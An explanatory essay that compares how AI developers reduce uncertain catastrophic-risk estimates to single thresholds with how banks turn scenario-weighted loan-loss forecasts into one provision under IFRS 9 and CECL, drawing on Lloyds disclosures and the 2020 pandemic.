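# Reporting catastrophic AI risk as a distribution or as a point threshold, with lessons from bank loan-loss provisioning

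## What is lost when an uncertain risk becomes one number

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish frontier safety frameworks. These describe how a company will look for severe risks in a new model, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it will do about any it finds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define thresholds at which such risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. Past incidents supply little data, so evaluators make rough estimates from test scores, expert opinion and models of how an attack might unfold. The company then usually publishes a much simpler conclusion, either that the model has or has not crossed a threshold or that its risk is "low".

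Banks have had a comparable task since 2018, when international accounting rules began requiring them to turn forecasts of loan losses into one figure in their accounts.

### Thresholds and labels

A point threshold is a single line with a set consequence for crossing it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts the thresholds in AI policy by what they measure. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A risk threshold concerns how probable and how severe a harm can be before it is unacceptable. A compute threshold concerns the amount of computation used to train a model, and the paper recommends using it only as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely.

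Other industries have long used risk thresholds. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

AI developers have mostly chosen capability thresholds instead. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, says in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that this is because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more closely tied to harm than computation is. But a capability is only a proxy for risk. How much harm follows from it depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and her colleagues therefore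 recommend setting a risk threshold first, working out which capabilities would push risk past it, and using those capabilities as the everyday trigger. That is sensible, but someone still has to make an uncertain estimate of risk to set the capability threshold, and a reader who sees only "not crossed" can't see that estimate.

Two years after the Seoul summit, companies' thresholds remain hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes them as ad hoc, thinly justified and often dependent on companies' internal tests, so outsiders struggle to check whether a model has crossed one.

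The European code of practice for general-purpose AI allows a developer to express an estimate of risk as a verbal label, such as "moderate" or "critical", or as a probability distribution. Replacing a label with a number does not by itself show how uncertain the estimate is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. It lists as unsolved how to present AI risk estimates so that people can act on them and still see the uncertainty.

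### Three views of one model

Suppose a developer asks a group of evaluators how dangerous a new model is. The model scores well on written tests about biological weapons, but nobody knows how well such scores predict a model's usefulness in a real attack. The evaluators consider three possibilities. They give a 60% chance that the hard part of an attack is laboratory skill that no chatbot supplies, in which case releasing the model would add 0.01 percentage points to the annual probability of a mass-casualty event. They give a 30% chance that the model would get some attackers past steps that now stop them, which would add 0.1 percentage points, and a 10% chance that it would remove the main obstacle, which would add 1 percentage point.

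These levels of risk and their weights form a distribution, which gives the values a quantity might take and how probable each one is. A distributional report would include the whole distribution. To compare the risk with a single threshold, though, someone has to reduce the distribution to one number, and there are several standard ways to do that.

The median is the middle of the distribution, the level that the true risk has an even chance of not exceeding. Here it is 0.01%, because that level alone carries more than half the weight. The mean multiplies each level by its weight and adds up the results:

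$$0.6 \times 0.01\% + 0.3 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 1\% = 0.136\%$$

A percentile works like the median with a different cut-off, so the true risk has a 95% chance of being at or below the 95th percentile. An exceedance probability instead starts from a threshold and gives the probability that the true risk is above it. With a threshold of 0.1%, only the 1% view is above it, so the exceedance probability is 10%.

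| Summary | Value | Against a threshold of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.01% | Passes, ten times under |
| Mean | 0.136% | Fails |
| 90th percentile | 0.1% | Exactly on the line |
| 95th percentile | 1% | Fails, ten times over |
| Exceedance probability | 10% | Depends on how large a chance of being over the line the rule tolerates |

The same evaluators with the same evidence can pass or fail a model depending on which summary of the risk distribution they use, a choice that has nothing to do with the model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model exceeds them. A limit of 0.1% a year doesn't meet that standard unless the rule also names the summary to use.

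If the evaluators believe their weights, the mean of 0.136% is the probability they should give to the model causing a mass-casualty event in the coming year, and it is the right number to use for a single decision. But a second group of evaluators who were quite sure that the risk is 0.136% would report the same mean, and further research would gain them little. For the group with three views, research that settled which view is right would have a 90% chance of putting the risk at or below the line and a 10% chance of showing that it is ten times the line. That is a strong reason to do the research before release, but readers can't see it if the report gives only the mean.

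The mean also depends heavily on the weight that is hardest to defend. Nearly three quarters of the 0.136% comes from the 1% view, which the evaluators think is only 10% likely. Shifting five percentage points of weight from that view to the 0.01% view would lower the mean to 0.0865%, below the threshold, and no test score could show that 10% was the right weight rather than 5%. The median has the opposite fault, since it would stay at 0.01% even if the worst view put the added risk at 50% a year.

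Earthquake engineers faced this problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the Electric Power Research Institute and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory each estimated the seismic hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Their medians were broadly similar, but the Livermore analysts allowed for more uncertainty, and their mean hazard was significantly higher (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026, *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*). Engineers design such plants to the mean or 84th-percentile hazard, so wider uncertainty generally means a more expensive design, a more complicated safety case or more accepted risk. Whoever pays for the plant would therefore prefer the analysts to be confident. US experts responded with formal guidelines for capturing expert uncertainty. Across thirty hazard studies, Aldama-Bustos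 and Douglas found that reported uncertainty varied more among those done outside the guidelines, although following the guidelines had little effect on the typical amount.

### Doubt about the method

The spread between the three views is model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the method behind an estimate is right, not chance variation in the method's results. Running the biology tests a hundred more times would measure the AI model's score more precisely, but it would not establish what the score implies about attacks.

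This kind of doubt matters most when the estimate is tiny. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, wrote out what a reader should do about that assumption. Call the report's figure *p*, the chance that its argument is flawed *f*, and the probability of catastrophe in that case *q*. The reader's own probability should then be:

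$$(1 - f) \times p + f \times q$$

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. The chance of a flaw may well be higher than one in a thousand. Ord et al. cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

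A flawed argument might overstate a risk as well as understate it. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities, but argue that when an estimate is near zero, the true value cannot be much lower, so nearly any alternative is higher. They do not consider estimating such risks hopeless, since a second, independent argument for safety reduces the chance that every argument is wrong.

The same formula applies to the biology example. Evaluators who published only their favoured view would report a risk of 0.01%. But they give that view only 60% of their belief, and the other 40% goes to views with an average risk of 0.325%. Weighting the two risks accordingly gives the mean of 0.136%, nearly fourteen times the published figure.

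The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a procedure for handling this uncertainty, set out in a guide for operators who want to change the terms on which it licensed a reactor. Where experts hold well-formed rival models, the guide describes analysts giving each model a probability that reflects their degree of belief in it, which is how the three views work. Operators then compare the mean with the guideline. The NRC treats an added core damage frequency below one in a million per reactor-year as very small and would not normally consider a change that added more than one in 100,000. It calls the lines between these regions "intentionally blurry", and its staff review an application more intensively the closer the result is to a line. Operators must also show that reasonable alternative assumptions would not significantly change the assessment. The biology example might not meet this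 requirement, because a difference of five percentage points changed its mean so much.

The guide also acknowledges that some contributions to risk go unanalysed and that their size is difficult or impossible to determine. Three views of how test scores carry over leave out any attack route that none of the evaluators thought of, and choosing a different percentile cannot correct that omission.

### Provisions and capital

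Banks are a useful comparison because they report uncertain future losses under written rules, have a motive to bias their estimates, and answer to a supervisor who checks those estimates.

A bank knows that some of its borrowers will default, without knowing which. *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the forum in which national supervisors agree common standards, gives the expected loss as a product:

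$$EL = PD \times EAD \times LGD$$

A bank calculates its expected loss by multiplying the probability of default (PD), the exposure at default (EAD, what borrowers owe when they stop paying) and the loss given default (LGD, the share the bank never recovers). If a bank has lent €100 million, expects 2% of it to default within the year and expects to lose 40% of the defaulted amount, its expected loss is €0.8 million. Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from AI misuse in the same way, multiplying the number of attempted attacks by the probability of success and the harm per success. For biological attacks, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number.

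Expected loss, called expected credit loss (ECL) in the accounting rules, is the probability-weighted average of the losses a bank may suffer on its loans. Banks calculate it by averaging over several economic scenarios. They treat it as an ordinary cost of lending and cover it with a provision, an amount set aside in their accounts that reduces reported profit.

Some years are far worse than the average, so banks hold capital against losses beyond the expected level. The Basel approach sizes this capital with an exceedance probability. Supervisors decide how often they are willing to see a bank become insolvent, which the formula puts at 0.1% a year. The bank then finds the loss it would exceed with only that probability, and capital covers the gap between this loss and the expected one. The current rules, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes, keep this division between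 expected and unexpected losses. A bank therefore takes two numbers from one distribution, a provision based on the mean and a capital requirement based on the tail. When an AI developer calls a risk "low", a reader can't tell whether the word describes the mean or the tail.

The comparison is inexact because the two distributions describe different things. The Basel curve describes how large a bank's losses might be in a given year. Much of the variation in those losses is due to chance, and the bank can check it against its records of past defaults. The evaluators' distribution describes uncertainty about the level of risk itself, and they have no such record to check it against. But banks face this uncertainty too when they have to estimate how bad a coming recession will be and whether a model fitted to calmer years will still work in it.

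Banks and AI companies are more alike in their motives for understating risk. A smaller provision means a higher reported profit, and the Basel Committee says that banks have an incentive to minimise their capital. For AI, Koessler and her colleagues expect risk thresholds to encourage artificially low estimates, because a company can use the subjectivity of the process to reach the result it wants "with an added veneer of plausibility". Experts seem to share the worry. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 specialists. Participants agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, with an average of 1.56 on a scale from −2 to 2. They also generally agreed that companies may underestimate risks, on purpose or not, to stay below a threshold.

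Much then depends on the reviewer's powers. Banks are subject to supervisory review, in which a public authority examines their estimates and can demand changes. An outside body that examines a developer's estimate without that power provides external review, and the developer can keep its number.

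## How IFRS 9 turns several economic scenarios into one provision

Under IAS 39, the international accounting standard in force before 2018, a bank could set aside a provision for a loan only once it had objective evidence of a loss, such as the borrower losing a job or no longer paying. Even a bank that expected a recession and could roughly estimate how many borrowers would default had to wait for that evidence.

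After the 2008 crisis, critics said that provisions made this way had been "too little, too late". ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, explained in a briefing for analysts that banks reported excess profits in good years because they had not yet charged for the losses building up in their loans, and then had to record much larger losses in bad years. BIS's *The new era of expected credit loss provisioning* describes a further suspicion that provisioning rules had encouraged too much lending in the boom and forced a sharp cut in the bust, partly through their effect on banks' capital. In 2009 the leaders of the G20 countries called for better rules. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) published a replacement, IFRS 9, in 2014, and it took effect on 1 January 2018.

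*Expected-Loss-Based Accounting for Impairment of Financial Instruments*, a study of the reform, notes that the old rule, by requiring evidence of a loss, limited banks' use of provisions to manage their reported earnings. IFRS 9 weakened this protection in exchange for earlier provisions, because a forecast is easier to manipulate than a record of missed payments. Researchers have since looked for signs that banks use their forecasts to manage earnings.

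The central rule, paragraph 5.5.17 of the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 9 Financial Instruments*, requires a bank to measure expected credit losses as "an unbiased and probability-weighted amount" by "evaluating a range of possible outcomes". The bank must also account for the time value of money and use whatever reasonable information about past events, current conditions and economic forecasts it can get without undue cost or effort.

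The estimate must be unbiased, which rules out caution as well as optimism. Under the standard's guidance, banks should estimate neither the worst case nor the best case, and should allow for the possibility of a loss even when the most likely outcome is no loss. Any margin of safety belongs in the bank's capital, because a bank that sets aside too much in a good year can release the excess in a bad one and so hide how bad it was.

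### The calculation for one loan

IFRS 9 prescribes no formula. A common method takes the Basel product of default probability, exposure and loss given default, works it out separately for each year of the loan's life, and discounts the results:

$$ECL = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{PD_t \times LGD_t \times EAD_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

The subscript *t* marks the year, and each default probability is today's estimate of the chance that the loan defaults in that year. The discount rate *r* is the loan's effective interest rate. Discounting makes a loss three years away count for less than the same loss next year.

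A hypothetical business loan has three years left, and the borrower repays it gradually. The interest rate is 5%, and if the borrower defaults, the bank expects to lose 40% of the balance owed at that point.

| Year | Owed at default | Probability of default in the year | Expected loss | Discounted at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £90,000 | 2% | £720 | £686 |
| 2 | £60,000 | 3% | £720 | £653 |
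| 3 | £30,000 | 3% | £360 | £311 |
| Total | | 8% | £1,800 | £1,650 |

The bank has a 92% chance of losing nothing on this loan and an 8% chance of losing between £12,000 and £36,000, so the £1,650 is an average rather than an amount it will actually lose. The average becomes useful when the bank has thousands of similar loans, because the good and bad luck of individual borrowers then largely cancels out.

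A recession, though, affects all the borrowers at once, so adding more loans doesn't average out its effect. The default probabilities in the table usually come from a model that relates past defaults to unemployment, house prices and interest rates. To predict future defaults with that model, the bank has to supply an economic forecast, and the £1,650 is only as accurate as that forecast.

### Averaging over four economies

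Banks therefore run the calculation several times, once for each of a handful of economic scenarios, and average the results. The probability a bank gives to each scenario is its scenario weight. Suppose a bank has done this for its whole loan book:

| Scenario | Loss | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upside | £40m | 30% | £12m |
| Base case | £60m | 30% | £18m |
| Downside | £120m | 30% | £36m |
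| Severe downside | £400m | 10% | £40m |
| Provision | | | £106m |

The bank's accounts would show a provision of £106m, with the severe scenario contributing the most despite having the smallest weight. If the bank had used only its base case, or central forecast, it would have set aside £60m.

That makes the provision sensitive to a weight that nobody can check very well. Each percentage point moved from the severe scenario to the base case lowers the provision by 1% of the difference between £400m and £60m, or £3.4m. With the same loans and the same four forecasts, cutting the severe scenario's weight from 10% to 5% in this way lowers the provision by £17m, to £89m, and raises the year's profit before tax by the same amount. Showing that 10% was right and 5% wrong would require a long record of severe recessions under roughly modern conditions, and no country has one. The evaluators in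 the biology example had the same difficulty with their 10% weight on the worst view.

The average is far above the base case for two reasons. The scenarios put 40% of the weight on economies worse than the central forecast and only 30% on a better one. Losses are also non-linear, growing faster and faster as the economy gets worse.

We can separate the two if we also assume that unemployment averages 4% in the upside, 5% in the base case, 7% in the downside and 10% in the severe scenario. Weighted average unemployment is then 5.8%. On a straight line between the base case and the downside, the loss at 5.8% unemployment would be £84m. The true curve lies below that line because it gets steeper as unemployment rises. A bank that fed the average economy into its model, instead of the central one, would therefore get a loss of at most £84m, so at least £22m of the £106m comes from the curvature.

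Mathematicians call this Jensen's inequality. If *L* is the loss, *x* is the state of the economy and the curve of *L* bends upwards, then the average of the losses is at least as large as the loss in the average economy:

$$E[L(x)] \geq L(E[x])$$

A bank therefore has to calculate the loss in each scenario first and then average the losses. If it averages the forecasts first, it gets a single forecast in which the worst scenario has been smoothed away, and later steps cannot recover it.

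Credit losses rise at an increasing rate as the economy worsens, partly because the probability of default and the share lost in a default rise together. In a recession, more firms default, and the equipment and buildings that secured their loans sell for less. If a recession tripled the default probabilities in the three-year loan above and raised the share lost from 40% to 60%, the expected loss would rise 4.5 times, to about £7,400.

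A borrower's equity protects a mortgage lender from losses only until house prices fall too far. Suppose a borrower owes £200,000 on a house worth £250,000. If prices fall by 10% and the borrower defaults, the sale still covers the debt, ignoring selling costs. After a 30% fall the bank loses £25,000, and after a 40% fall it loses £50,000. A forecast of mildly falling prices therefore gives almost no indication of what the bank would lose if prices fell by more than 20%.

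### The line between twelve months and a lifetime

The method described so far has no thresholds. IFRS 9 adds one to determine how many years of losses a bank must count.

When a bank makes a loan, it sets aside only enough to cover the losses it expects from defaults in the next twelve months. If it later finds a "significant increase in credit risk", it must cover the losses it expects over the loan's remaining life, as Mazars' *IFRS for Financial Instruments* (2019) explains. Accountants call the first group of loans stage 1 and the second stage 2. Loans that have already gone bad are in stage 3, and the bank must cover lifetime losses on those too.

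*Impairment of Financial Assets (IFRS 9)* explains that the twelve-month figure covers the losses that would follow from a default within the year, adjusted by the probability of that default. It is not the total of the payments that the bank expects to miss over the coming year. In the three-year example, the twelve-month figure is the £686 in the first row of the table.

If the bank decides that the risk on this loan has increased significantly, the provision rises from £686 to £1,650. It more than doubles even if the borrower's prospects have worsened only slightly, by just enough to reach the bank's threshold. If a slightly worse forecast pushed 10,000 such loans over the threshold at once, the bank would have to set aside another £9.6m. The jump is larger on a mortgage with twenty years left, because the first year accounts for a much smaller share of expected lifetime losses.

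The IASB accepted this because a lender's interest rate already includes a charge for the losses it expected when it made the loan. Booking all those losses on the first day would count the cost before any of the income that pays for it. The lender is undercompensated only if the loan later deteriorates. US accounting rules have no such threshold, and banks there book lifetime losses from the start. This removes the jump but makes a new loan look expensive on the day it is made.

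The test is for deterioration, so it compares a loan's risk of default today with its risk when the loan was made. A loan whose annual probability of default has risen from 0.5% to 2% may well be in stage 2, while one that has been at 2% all along stays in stage 1. IFRS 9 doesn't set a number for how large an increase is significant, so each bank chooses its own trigger. However, a payment more than 30 days late is presumed to indicate a significant increase unless the bank has evidence to the contrary.

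The standard comes with invented cases to guide that choice, and one of them shows how much room it leaves for judgment. In it, the IFRS Foundation describes a loan from Bank B to a group called Company C. The bank expects market conditions to keep deteriorating, but two of the company's subsidiaries have stable sales, and a planned restructuring will make its debt easier to refinance. Bank B concludes that credit risk has not increased significantly, so it raises its estimate of twelve-month losses and leaves the loan in stage 1. That seems a fair reading of the facts, but another careful bank could have given more weight to the market and booked lifetime losses. An auditor would have had trouble proving either bank wrong.

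Lloyds Banking Group's *Q1 2026 results* (2026) show how much provisions can differ between stages. At the end of March 2026, the group, a large British lender with about two-thirds of its loans in UK mortgages, had set aside £842 million for £437 billion of stage 1 loans and £1,196 million for £44 billion of stage 2 loans. A pound of lending in stage 2 therefore carried roughly 14 times the provision of a pound in stage 1. Much of that difference is justified because stage 2 loans are more likely to default, but the published totals don't show how much of it comes from the switch to lifetime losses.

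### What a reader of Lloyds's figures can see

Lloyds uses four scenarios. At the end of 2025 it gave them the same weights as the invented bank did: 30% each for the upside, base case and downside, and 10% for the severe downside. It publishes the weights and the provision it would have made if it had put 100% of the weight on each scenario in turn, broken down by type of lending.

| End of 2025, £m | Upside | Base case | Downside | Severe downside | Weighted |
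|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK mortgages | 466 | 635 | 1,062 | 2,068 | 856 |
| Credit cards | 498 | 579 | 674 | 777 | 603 |
| Commercial banking | 690 | 789 | 1,010 | 1,414 | 888 |
| All lending | 2,591 | 2,987 | 3,797 | 5,400 | 3,353 |

The bottom row includes some smaller categories. All figures are on the "underlying" basis that Lloyds uses for internal management. Its statutory provision is £125m lower because of an accounting adjustment for loans it acquired with another bank.

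Readers can check that 30% of each of the first three totals plus 10% of the fourth comes to £3,353m, and can substitute other weights if they disagree with these. Moving five points from the severe downside to the base case would reduce the provision by about £121m, or under 4%. The effect is much smaller than in the invented example because Lloyds's severe-scenario total is less than twice its base-case total, instead of nearly seven times. Still, £121m is 15% of the £795m the group charged against its profits for bad loans in 2025.

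Most of the non-linearity comes from mortgages. Between the base case and the severe downside, mortgage losses more than triple, while credit card losses rise by about a third. Collateral protects a mortgage lender until the house's value falls below the debt, whereas credit card lending has no collateral. Together, the four scenarios add £366m to what Lloyds would have set aside on its base case alone, and mortgages account for £221m of that.

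A separate test of house prices supports the same conclusion. Lloyds calculated that house price growth 10 percentage points higher than assumed, phased in over ten quarters, would cut its mortgage provision by £172m, while growth 10 points lower would add £261m. The two amounts would be equal if losses changed linearly with house prices. The bank warns that, in practice, unemployment and interest rates would change along with house prices.

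Lloyds also describes the economy assumed in each column, so readers can judge how severe the severe downside is. In the version it used in March 2026, unemployment in that scenario averages 10.5% in 2027, against 5.4% in the base case, and house prices fall by a total of about 31% over five years. These descriptions also make it possible to estimate how provisions change with unemployment. Over the five years, unemployment averages 3.6% in the upside, 5.0% in the base case, 7.1% in the downside and 9.4% in the severe downside, and total provisions for March were close to those in the table. Compared with the base case, each extra point of average unemployment goes with about £380m more provision in the downside and about £550m more in the severe downside, while each point less in the upside goes with about £280m less. The amount per point clearly grows as the scenarios worsen, though other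 variables also differ between them, so these figures don't isolate the effect of unemployment.

Lloyds has kept its weights fixed for several years and changes its scenarios instead. When its base case gets worse, its method also generates worse downside and severe downside scenarios. Other banks adjust the weights. Deloitte, the accounting firm, found that UK lenders' weights had shifted towards the base case and the downside by the end of 2025. Either approach can be unbiased, but fixing the weights prevents a manager from changing them to increase reported profit, which a manager might be tempted to do when profit is low.

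British authorities have pushed for this kind of openness. Accounting standards already required some disclosure about uncertainty in estimates, but in 2017, as banks were preparing for IFRS 9, three regulators decided that investors would need more. They sponsored the Taskforce on Disclosures about Expected Credit Losses, whose members included people who prepare bank accounts and people who use them. One sponsor, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees accounting and auditing in the UK, wanted banks to explain clearly the judgements management had made and the uncertainty in their calculations. The taskforce's recommendations of late 2018 include disclosing how a bank brings economic forecasts into its estimate.

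The recommendations are not accounting law, but the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, backs them. In February 2021 it told banks' finance chiefs in a letter that it expected banks to adopt the recommendations in full, according to Forvis Mazars' *PRA's dear CFO letter on 'disclosures about IFRS 9 ECL accounting'*. It accepted that some banks might not manage every item at once. The taskforce revised its guidance in September 2022. KPMG's *Recommendations for large banks to enhance ECL disclosures to meet investors' needs* (2022) highlights more detail on the adjustments that managers make by judgement, finer breakdowns, and figures that investors can compare across banks.

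### What four scenarios leave out

Lloyds's table is much more informative than the single figure of £3,353m, but it falls well short of a full distribution. Taken literally, it implies a 10% chance that the right provision would turn out to be above £4.5 billion, because only the severe downside is above that level. It implies the same 10% for £4 billion and £5 billion, and zero for £6 billion. These aren't realistic probabilities, because the severe scenario represents a range of bad recessions, some worse than the one Lloyds modelled. The table doesn't show how quickly the probability falls beyond that scenario.

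Each column is also an average. The £5,400m is what Lloyds expects to lose if the severe downside happens exactly as described. Actual losses in such a recession could be higher or lower, depending on which firms failed and what their assets sold for, and the table doesn't show that range.

The severe figure is probably too low even as an average. Lloyds assigns each loan to a stage once, using the borrower's weighted-average probability of default, and keeps it there in all four columns. If the bank came to regard the severe downside as certain, those probabilities would rise, many more loans would move into stage 2, and it would have to count lifetime losses on them. The £121m effect of moving five points of weight has the same problem, because it leaves out any loans that would change stage as a result. Lloyds discloses that it holds the stages constant. In 2025 it began letting loans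 change stage in its separate tests of unemployment and house prices, but not in the main table.

The most serious omission is model uncertainty. All four columns come from the same models. If those models understate how many borrowers default when unemployment reaches 10%, the severe column and the weighted average are both too low, and changing the weights does not correct the error in either. Lloyds also builds the other three scenarios around its base case, so all four share a starting point. The three views in the biology example were rival accounts of how the world works, whereas a bank's scenarios are different futures under a single account, so a table of them can show a reassuringly wide range even when that account is wrong.

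The PRA evidently regards this as a current problem. In September 2025 it reported on its latest review of auditors' written reports on large UK lenders. A&O Shearman's *UK PRA issues Dear CFO letter on IFRS 9 expected credit losses* (2025) summarises the PRA's finding that model risk remained elevated, because borrowers now face different threats from those that banks built their models to capture. Lloyds does not publish a column showing the provision under an alternative model, which would give investors some idea of how much this risk matters.

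Comparing one table with the next can also mislead, because opposing changes can offset each other. Between December 2025 and March 2026, a conflict in the Middle East worsened Lloyds Banking Group's economic outlook, and the bank estimated that this added £151m to its provision. Yet the total fell slightly, from £3,353m to £3,343m, as did the figure for the severe downside, even though the base case now assumed a weaker economy. Over the same three months, the bank had recalibrated its models to reflect borrowers' good recent record and reduced its overlays, the adjustments managers make for risks they think the models miss.

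## The 2020 pandemic as a test of expected-loss models

In the spring of 2020, governments closed much of the economy to slow the spread of Covid-19, and banks had to forecast their losses in a recession unlike any in their records. European banks had been using IFRS 9 for two years, and most large and mid-sized American banks had switched to a different expected-loss standard on 1 January 2020. Economists could therefore compare the two standards under the same shock. They could also compare expected-loss accounting with the method it replaced, because many smaller American banks had not yet switched.

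### Lifetime losses from the first day

The American standard is called CECL, for current expected credit losses. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, issued it in 2016 in response to the same complaints that produced IFRS 9. CECL has no stages. When a bank makes a loan, it immediately sets aside an allowance for the losses it expects over the loan's whole life.

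On the three-year loan described earlier, an IFRS 9 bank starts with a provision of £686 and a CECL bank with about £1,650. Suppose a recession then triples the probability of default in every year and leaves the share lost in a default unchanged. The CECL provision rises by £3,300, to £4,950. If the IFRS 9 bank keeps the loan in stage 1, its provision rises by £1,372, to £2,058. If it decides that credit risk has increased significantly and moves the loan to stage 2, its provision rises by £4,264, also to £4,950. The same recession can therefore add either less or more to an IFRS 9 bank's provision than to a CECL bank's, depending on that decision.

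IFRS 9 makes banks weigh a range of outcomes. CECL has no such requirement, according to the European Banking Authority's *Differences in provisioning practices in the United States and the European Union* (2021), so an American bank may use a single economic forecast, though some use several. The invented bank with four scenarios would have set aside £60m on its base case alone, against £106m on the weighted average. Under CECL, a bank that wanted to cover the other £46m could choose a gloomier forecast or add the money by judgement, which American bankers call a qualitative adjustment. Pinello and Puschaver examined selected disclosures from 2020 in *Implementing CECL During the Pandemic* and concluded that management's judgement often influenced the models' results and sometimes overrode them.

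### Why the models failed

US unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.7% in April. It had peaked at 10% after the 2008 crisis, so models fitted to the previous few decades included no evidence of how borrowers behave at 14.7%. The software would still produce a figure by extrapolating, but nobody knew how unemployment that high would affect loan losses.

State support broke the link between unemployment and default. In an ordinary recession, people who lose their jobs start to miss mortgage payments. In 2020 many governments subsidised wages or sent money to households, guaranteed loans to businesses, and encouraged lenders to offer payment holidays, which let borrowers postpone what they owed. In *Covid-19*, a letter to bank chief executives, Sam Woods (2020), the head of the PRA, warned that a temporary loss of income would not necessarily have the consequences it had in the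 past. Lenders had not yet had enough time or information to reflect this in their models.

Suppose past data implied that each extra percentage point of unemployment adds 0.4 points to the annual default rate. An 11-point rise would then add 4.4 points, more than tripling a normal rate of 2%. That estimate could be too low, since losses tend to accelerate as the economy worsens, or far too high, since the state was paying many of the people who had stopped working. Nobody could measure either effect, so managers couldn't be sure whether to raise or lower the model's estimate.

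Using several scenarios did not help much because each went through the same model. The forecasts were also out of date. The European Central Bank (ECB) published economic projections on 12 March that used information from the end of February and left out the lockdowns.

### The guidance of March and April

Supervisors worried that provisions would be procyclical, meaning they would make the recession worse. A large provision reduces a bank's capital, a bank short of capital lends less, and less lending pushes more borrowers into default. Between 26 March and 1 April, the PRA, the IASB and the ECB all gave banks written guidance on using IFRS 9 in the crisis.

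The IASB's *IFRS 9 and covid-19* (2020) did not change the standard. It told companies not to apply their existing methods "mechanically" and to update their scenarios and weights as conditions changed. If their models could not reflect the pandemic, they would need to consider overlays. It also said that offering payment holidays to a whole class of borrowers should not automatically count as a significant increase in credit risk for all their loans.

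Woods made the same point about payment holidays. Banks had treated a holiday as a fairly reliable sign of trouble because they granted one only after checking the borrower's finances. Now they were granting holidays without investigation, so a holiday was little evidence of whether someone could repay over the life of the loan. He expected most of any change in provisions that March to come from overlays. He also advised banks to treat the shock as temporary and to let their forecasts return to long-run trends much faster than usual.

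The speed of that return has a large effect on the provision. Suppose a bank has a business loan of €100,000 with five years left, repayable at the end, and would lose 40% of it in a default. At a default probability of 2% a year, the expected lifetime loss is €4,000, ignoring discounting. If the probability rises to 8% for one year and then returns to 2%, the expected loss is €6,400. If it stays at 8% for three years before returning to 2%, the expected loss is €11,200. The slower recovery makes the increase in the provision three times as large.

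In *IFRS 9 in the context of the coronavirus (COVID-19) pandemic* (2020), a letter to large euro-area banks, the ECB's chief supervisor, Andrea Enria, noted that the way banks extend a short-term forecast may affect provisions more than the short-term shock does. Banks were to start from the ECB's March projections and use their own judgement to allow for lockdowns and state support. The ECB would not object if they assumed a rebound within 2020. Enria also asked them to consider provisioning for lifetime losses on a portion of a group of loans without identifying which borrowers were in trouble. That seems the best suggestion in any of the three documents, since a bank might know that roughly a fifth of the restaurants it lent to would fail long before it knew which ones.

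Although IFRS 9 requires an unbiased estimate, the guidance leaned towards lower provisions. Woods wanted to reduce the risk of error in both directions, but he warned only that overstated losses would make banks restrict credit unnecessarily. Six days before his letter, the journalist Robert Peston (2020) described the Bank's approach to loan losses under the headline *Bank of England tells banks to turn half a blind eye*, and called it "probably appropriate" given the damage that a halt in lending would do.

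Supervisors could also protect lending by reducing a provision's effect on capital while leaving the loss estimate alone. European rules, which still applied in Britain, let banks add back to their capital up to 70% of certain new provisions during 2020. American regulators let banks that adopted CECL that year delay its effect on their capital for two years and then phase it in over three. This kind of relief lets a bank report the loss it expects without having to cut lending, and investors still see the estimate.

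By the end of the year, the ECB's concern had changed. In November, Bloomberg's *ECB Warns European Banks May Need More Bad-Loan Provisions* (2020) reported that the ECB thought banks would probably have to set aside more for bad loans once state support ended. *Same same but different* (Behn and Couaillier, 2023) describes a further ECB letter, sent on 4 December, that put greater emphasis on sound risk management and on assigning loans to the appropriate stage.

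### Three ways to build an overlay

Suppose a bank has lent £1 billion to hotels and restaurants, and its model gives these borrowers a 3% chance of defaulting within a year. If the bank loses 40% of the balance in a default, its twelve-month provision is £12 million.

Managers who think the model has missed the effect of lockdowns can adjust this sector alone. They might downgrade every hotel and restaurant to a credit rating that implies a 10% chance of default, which raises the provision to £40m and makes the overlay £28m. If they also move the loans to stage 2, the bank must count lifetime losses and the overlay grows. An outsider who knows the hotel trade can dispute the 10%, and anyone with the default records can check it a year later.

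Managers can also alter the model's inputs. If forecasters expect 12% unemployment, but managers believe wage subsidies will hold defaults to the level the model would predict at 8%, they can enter 8%. This changes the provision on every loan the model covers, and readers may not realise that managers have adjusted anything. The EBA's *Main takeaways from the IFRS 9 monitoring report* (2022) lists practices that need closer supervision, including smoothing the path of GDP, keeping forecasts from before the pandemic, and changing scenarios or weights to reduce the effect of the worst case.

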